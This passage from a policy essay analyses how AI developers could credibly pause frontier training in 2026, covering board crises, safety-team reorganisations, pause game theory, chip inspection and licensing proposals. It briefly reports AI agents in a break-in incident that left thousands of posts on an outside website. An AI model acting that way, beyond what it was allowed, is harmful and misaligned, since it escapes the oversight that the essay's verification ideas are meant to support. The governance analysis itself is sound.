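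The directors were under personal pressure too. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her. The lawyer had warned that directors could be breaking their legal duties if the company fell apart. Toner thought letting it fall apart could be consistent with its mission of making sure AI benefits humanity.

Altman's dismissal was not a decision to stop a training run, however. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. These findings call for some caution because the firm's client was the board that had replaced the directors under review, but Toner's own examples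 are mostly about honesty.

The crisis is therefore good evidence that a board can lose to its chief executive despite having the votes, but weaker evidence of how a refusal on safety grounds would turn out. Employees might react differently to a 60-day pause with published reasons than to the sudden loss of their leader. Many employees also signed the 2026 open letter on slowing development, so their support could make a stop last.

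Before November 2023, an outsider could have spotted the weakness of OpenAI's board by asking who would have the chips, the staff and the model's weights the day after a refusal, since Microsoft's role was public. Google's outside council and Axon's ethics board were weaker still, because Google could close the council and Axon could overrule the board.

### Reorganising the reviewer

A company can weaken a review body by splitting up its work or changing whom it reports to, without dismissing anyone. Outsiders will find this harder to judge than dismissals, because companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons.

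In July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams were told they would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over. OpenAI had now placed its safety staff under a research leader twice in less than two years.

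The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

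OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The newspaper and OpenAI agree on who does the work, but not on whether those people still form a team.

Whether somebody can still assess all the risks together and delay a launch matters more than the name. A model's hacking skill and its ability to speed up AI research may each fall just below a threshold, and specialists who assess them separately could miss what the model can do with both. Jain's position partly addresses this problem, if she has the time and authority to combine the assessments. But specialists who work beside the people building a model may find problems sooner than a separate team would.

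Within two months of the reported change, OpenAI had restricted work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It probably would have done neither if its reviewers had lost all influence. But the Hugging Face break-in had just put the company under intense public scrutiny, so its behaviour that summer may not show how the new structure works when scrutiny is lower.

A tight schedule can weaken a review team even when its place in the organisation hasn't changed. In 2024 OpenAI knew that its preparedness team would have little time to test GPT-4o before the launch. A company representative, quoted by the Sun Journal, said that the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks, and that the company would have launched an earlier, already tested version if the results had been alarming. That fallback was sensible because it let reviewers reject the new version without cancelling the launch. Still, a launch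 date set before testing begins is a warning sign that outsiders can sometimes see.

Companies can also rewrite the rule and leave the reviewers alone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

### The dismissals and departures of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, that Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside review, and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

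OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. In a statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight groups: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been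 given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a researcher who shares too much with an assessor may be careless but well-meaning. But the dismissals could weaken review even if all were justified. The remaining employees may decide that talking frankly to an outside assessor is too risky, and OpenAI's refusal to say what the three did wrong leaves them guessing what they may share. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end METR's work or narrow its access.

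A month earlier, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already complained about the access in a letter to Altman. The letter cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts that the agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. One of the easiest checks an outsider can make is whether the period an assessor may examine is as long as the events themselves. The senator also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee. The public would not ordinarily learn the answer, because the committee advises the board in private.

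David Robinson left OpenAI voluntarily at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. No report has linked his departure to the dismissals.

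The company's head of ethics and its chief futurist had also left not long before, according to the Chinese news report *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (IT之家, 2026). A run of departures is a visible but imprecise warning, because people also leave fast-growing companies for better pay or new projects, or because they are exhausted. Outsiders would need to know the turnover in other departments to tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually often. They can more easily check whether the company fills the posts, how long that takes, and whether the successors have the same access and right to object.

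## Making a promise to stop believable

A developer can have independent reviewers and still fail to convince anyone that it will stop when those reviewers tell it to. A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason to break its promise. When a developer pauses, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it stopped for safety or because a training run was going badly.

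### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to pause a dangerous kind of training. The table shows scores for how well each developer does, with A's score first.

| | B pauses | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A runs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 3 by pausing and 4 by running. If B runs, A scores 0 by pausing and 1 by running. Running is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore run and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

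Suppose a company caught running during an agreed pause pays a penalty, *F*, and the chance of being caught is *d*. Running while the rival pauses then brings 4 − *dF* on average. Pausing brings 3, so the pause holds when *dF* is at least 1. If the rival runs, A gets 1 − *dF* on average by running and 0 by pausing, so the condition is the same.

The penalty must be much larger when inspectors miss many violations. If they catch every violation, a penalty of 1 is enough. If they catch half, it must be 2, and if they catch one in ten, it must be 10, which is two and a half times a lone runner's score. A company might not be able to pay that much. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If running alone were worth $100 million more to a company than pausing, that fine would amount to a penalty of 0.01, too small to keep the company from running even if inspectors caught every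 violation.

Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a company that has paused. If that happens with probability *f*, pausing brings 3 − *fF*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ 1. With detection at 50% and false accusations at 10%, the penalty must be at least 2.5 instead of 2. With false accusations at 40%, it must be at least 10.

A third developer outside the agreement creates a different problem, because it can give A and B reason to lobby for the agreement's repeal, or never to sign it. Suppose the third developer keeps running, a paused company scores 0 whenever anyone else runs, and companies running alongside each other score 1. The same penalty still keeps A and B from running, but they now score 0 each under the agreement and could score 1 each without it. The outsider matters less the further behind it is. If it trails by a year, a two-month pause might lower A's and B's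 scores only from 3 to 2.5, and they would still prefer the agreement to a race.

Companies that expect to face this choice repeatedly may cooperate without a penalty. Suppose each company pauses as long as the other does, but never pauses again after catching the other cheating. With perfect detection, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If each violation has only a 10% chance of detection, the chance of another round must be at least 83%. A developer that thinks the next model could decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

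The scores are invented, and the events of 2026 do not fully fit them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without an agreement or a penalty, probably in part because another incident would have hurt them too. The game describes a harder case, where the danger falls mostly on others and the company expects to profit by continuing.

### A safety pause or a failed run

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, described online commenters' doubts about OpenAI's August pause. They asked what evidence outsiders could see that the security work was complete. Some wondered whether other laboratories would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs, and others dismissed the announcement as marketing. The timing also invited suspicion, because investors were reportedly unhappy that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter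 to the second, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

There is no evidence that the August pause covered for a failed run, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. But a company whose run has already failed loses nothing by announcing a pause, so the announcement alone cannot show whether the run had failed. This doubt also makes the first problem worse, because a rival that suspects a failed run has no reason to match the pause.

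Some records would help distinguish a real safety pause from a decision to abandon a run that had gone badly. Before a run, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its written loss forecast, a short code that hides the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. If the run had gone badly, its loss would be well above the forecast. A real safety pause should also follow a dated alarm or test result. Records of what the chips did next would show whether the company fixed its safeguards or moved on to another capabilities run. None of this evidence is conclusive, since a run can be both disappointing and dangerous. Most of it is also confidential, so someone outside the company's control has to be able to see it.

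### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that investors would not have the only say over its board. Under the design it published in 2023, the trustees own no Anthropic shares, but a special class of stock lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust therefore influences a training run only indirectly. It helps choose the directors, who oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the run goes ahead.

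The 2023 design lets a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this more important, because many new shareholders will have bought in for the returns. Yicai, which published Liu's article, reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders shares with extra votes, as a second defence alongside the trust. If the founders held 15% of the shares, for example, and their shares carried ten votes each instead of one, they would have about 64% of all votes, and public investors could not dismantle the trust by themselves. But the founders include Amodei, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, so the extra votes would also give him more power.

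The trust's record gives little reassurance that a promise to stop would be kept. There is no public case of the trustees halting a training run or a release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, under rules that required the board only to consult the trustees.

### OpenAI's committee and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025, two years after its old board dismissed Altman and failed to keep him out. The company became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated mission as well as shareholders, and a nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, has examined how well OpenAI is honoring them.

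One concession forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Another concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which includes training, but it has express power to halt only releases. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might include training runs. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped the large run that restarted on 28 August.

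The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions had also held up models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. That is a better record than most company committees can show, although Kolter was describing his own committee and the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

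Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members work part-time. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September. It is unclear what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

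These terms are harder to undo than a safety framework because OpenAI agreed to them with two state governments. The nonprofit must approve certain changes in writing and give 21 days' notice of some of them. The advocacy groups want OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would continue after a share listing.

OpenAI's own rule on training has less legal force. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this new framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, it omits the older *Preparedness Framework*'s duty to stop development at the Critical level.

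OpenAI's charter, which the agreements require it to adopt, also contains an unusual promise. If a careful project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. In the pause game, that would remove a rival instead of just delaying it. OpenAI has said little about who would decide whether the condition had been met.

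### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and in November Amodei wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

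Embedded evaluators would address doubts about a pause most directly, because they could see the forecast, the alarm and the chip records for themselves. But they cannot stop anything, and the company can withdraw their access unless a law requires it. They may also be unable to share what they see. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, had to rely largely on METR's judgement because so much of the evidence was confidential.

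Amodei draws on the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work on site. Such supervisors can come under pressure. An examiner whom the New York Federal Reserve had placed at Goldman Sachs sued in 2013, claiming that her superiors had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Federal Reserve denied it, and a court dismissed the case the next year without establishing who was right.

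Anthropic has suggested some protections. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* describes a proposed law that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no other financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds regular public reports on a developer's overall risk. Developers would still pay their own assessors. Paying assessors from a common fund, financed by a levy on all developers, would weaken that financial tie.

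### Employees who report, and courts that award damages

Employees can expose a broken pause even when no evaluator is present. If 20 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would be about 88%. If fear lowered each person's chance to 2%, it would be about 33%. In the game, the penalty needed to hold a pause would be about 1.1 when the chance of a report is 88% and 3 when it is 33%.

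California's AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and the bill Anthropic proposed includes whistleblower protections too. These protections do not require anyone to stop a training run, and they help only if staff know what they may say and to whom. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers left that unclear.

Liability makes a company pay after harm has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety regulations. Both men think liability is necessary but not enough. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. If a disaster cost $10 trillion and the responsible company was worth $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the damage. Courts are also slow, and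 if a reckless training run happens to end safely, usually nobody has a claim.

### Pausing together without breaking competition law

If developers could pause at the same time, none would have to fall behind. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops the relevant work, and the other developers learn of the result and stop similar work. Each developer resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

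Such agreements may be illegal. US competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to hold back their products can look like a plan to limit supply. A safety motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A court might be more lenient toward a short pause after a failed test, but companies cannot be sure in advance. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

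Under the Defense Production Act, US officials can approve voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against competition claims, as they did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A law could also order every developer to pause, and companies would then not need to agree with one another.

The closest thing to official coordination so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Because the accord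 is voluntary, a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

### Checking the chips

Inspectors could also verify a pause by checking what a developer's chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record the weights they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a history of its declared training runs, and the inspectors would check that the recorded weights are consistent with that history.

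Inspecting even a small sample of chips can expose secret training. Suppose a paused developer has 50,000 chips and secretly trains on 500 of them. Inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 500. Examining 200 raises this to about 87%, which would lower the penalty needed to deter cheating from about 1.6 times the developer's gain to about 1.15 times.

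These figures assume that inspectors know where all the chips are, so they would miss a run on rented chips in another country. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining, because much of it is running the model on tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. As training becomes more efficient, a hidden run needs fewer chips. There is no public example of a government checking a frontier developer's pause in this way.

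### Amodei's five principles and a licence to train

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would combine several of these devices. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describe its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
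- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or assessors they license would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** The law would impose a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, at first 60 to 90 days.
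- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. A licence is the only device here that would bind the training run itself and that management could not waive. It would cover every developer in the country, so no company there would have to pause alone. Only legislators could repeal it, but any federal bill to create it would need the president's signature, and Trump has said he opposes robust regulation.

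A licensing system depends on the powers and staff of the agency that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier proposal for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A licence to train should instead make a run wait until the agency decides. That rule protects the public when the agency is slow, but it could leave harmless runs waiting for months, as virologists have waited since 2025.

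### OpenAI's limits

Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can surpass them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

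OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 7 means that a model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Like Pachocki's loss limits, perplexity would miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a better test of danger but harder to express as a number.

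As Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the game, *d* and *F* are both unspecified. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI accepted that a developer should have to prove its safeguards before moving on. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman had gone further at the Security Council in September, arguing that companies should not train a model at all without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

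OpenAI wrote that its September halt had come at "a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged such disadvantages. Accepting them is some evidence of sincerity, but it also means that each company is asking for rules that would spare it from bearing them alone.

### Would the rules slow AI enough?

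Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He supports the first three principles. He thinks the government should be able to block training, even though its decisions will be contested, because the alternative is to trust the companies. He mainly objects to the size of the delays. The group's model gives these median estimates, which Lifland stresses are very uncertain.

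| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost. The estimates for the 14-day wait are also well below Häggström's 84 days, probably because he assumed that each wait would stop progress completely.

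The AI Futures Project believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is the third-developer problem again. Amodei also wants talks with China, but Lifland thinks Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be nearly enough.

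The group also prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds. Caps have a practical advantage because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can agree on whether safeguards match a model's abilities. The disadvantage is that careful and careless companies would face the same limit.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but thinks Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. He is also unconvinced that Anthropic improves its rivals' practices by staying ahead. He thinks its lead encourages them to race towards superintelligence too, and that its own standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

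### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Both proposals come from companies that could benefit if regulation kept competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in the existing leaders.

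The worry is reasonable because many of the costs are fixed. If tests, evaluators and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A cap on research computing could also keep the companies in their current order.

Capability thresholds would at first hold back the leading developer, which reaches each one before its rivals and has to wait while they catch up. They would favor established companies later, when newcomers have to pass the same tests with fewer staff and less money. A public agency could reduce that advantage by doing the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. Letting the companies write the thresholds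 would be a much stronger sign of regulatory capture than having thresholds at all.

### A checklist for a go/no-go process

Outsiders can ask any frontier developer the following questions. They should not average the answers, because a strict threshold is useless if the chief executive can waive it. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published rules that convincingly answered the second question.

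| Question | Convincing answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does a run need approval to start and to continue? | Gates before pretraining, before reinforcement learning and at set checkpoints | Rules that cover only release |
| Who can refuse, and who can overrule them? | A committee whose refusal stands unless the directors vote to override it and publish their reasons | A chief executive who takes advice and then decides |
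| Would a refusal survive the next day? | Chips and weights that stay locked without the reviewers' approval | A partner that could hire the staff and carry on |
| Which result stops the run? | Named tests and scores, lodged with an outsider in advance | Managers who decide what is "adequate" after seeing the results |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear? | The run waits | Reviewers have to prove that it is dangerous |
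| Can staff stop a run quickly? | Recent unannounced drills, with published results | A shutdown system that nobody has tested |
| Can outsiders confirm a pause? | Evaluators with records for the whole period and the right to publish their conclusions | A company announcement |
| Would cheating pay? | A penalty that, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain | A fine the company would hardly notice |
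| What allows a restart? | Written conditions, a decision date and someone outside the project to certify the repairs | Project leaders who certify their own repairs |
| Who can change these rules? | Changes need outside consent and long public notice | Management can rewrite them during a run |
| Has the process ever stopped something valuable? | A dated refusal, with reasons and an estimate of the cost | Examples drawn only from minor projects |
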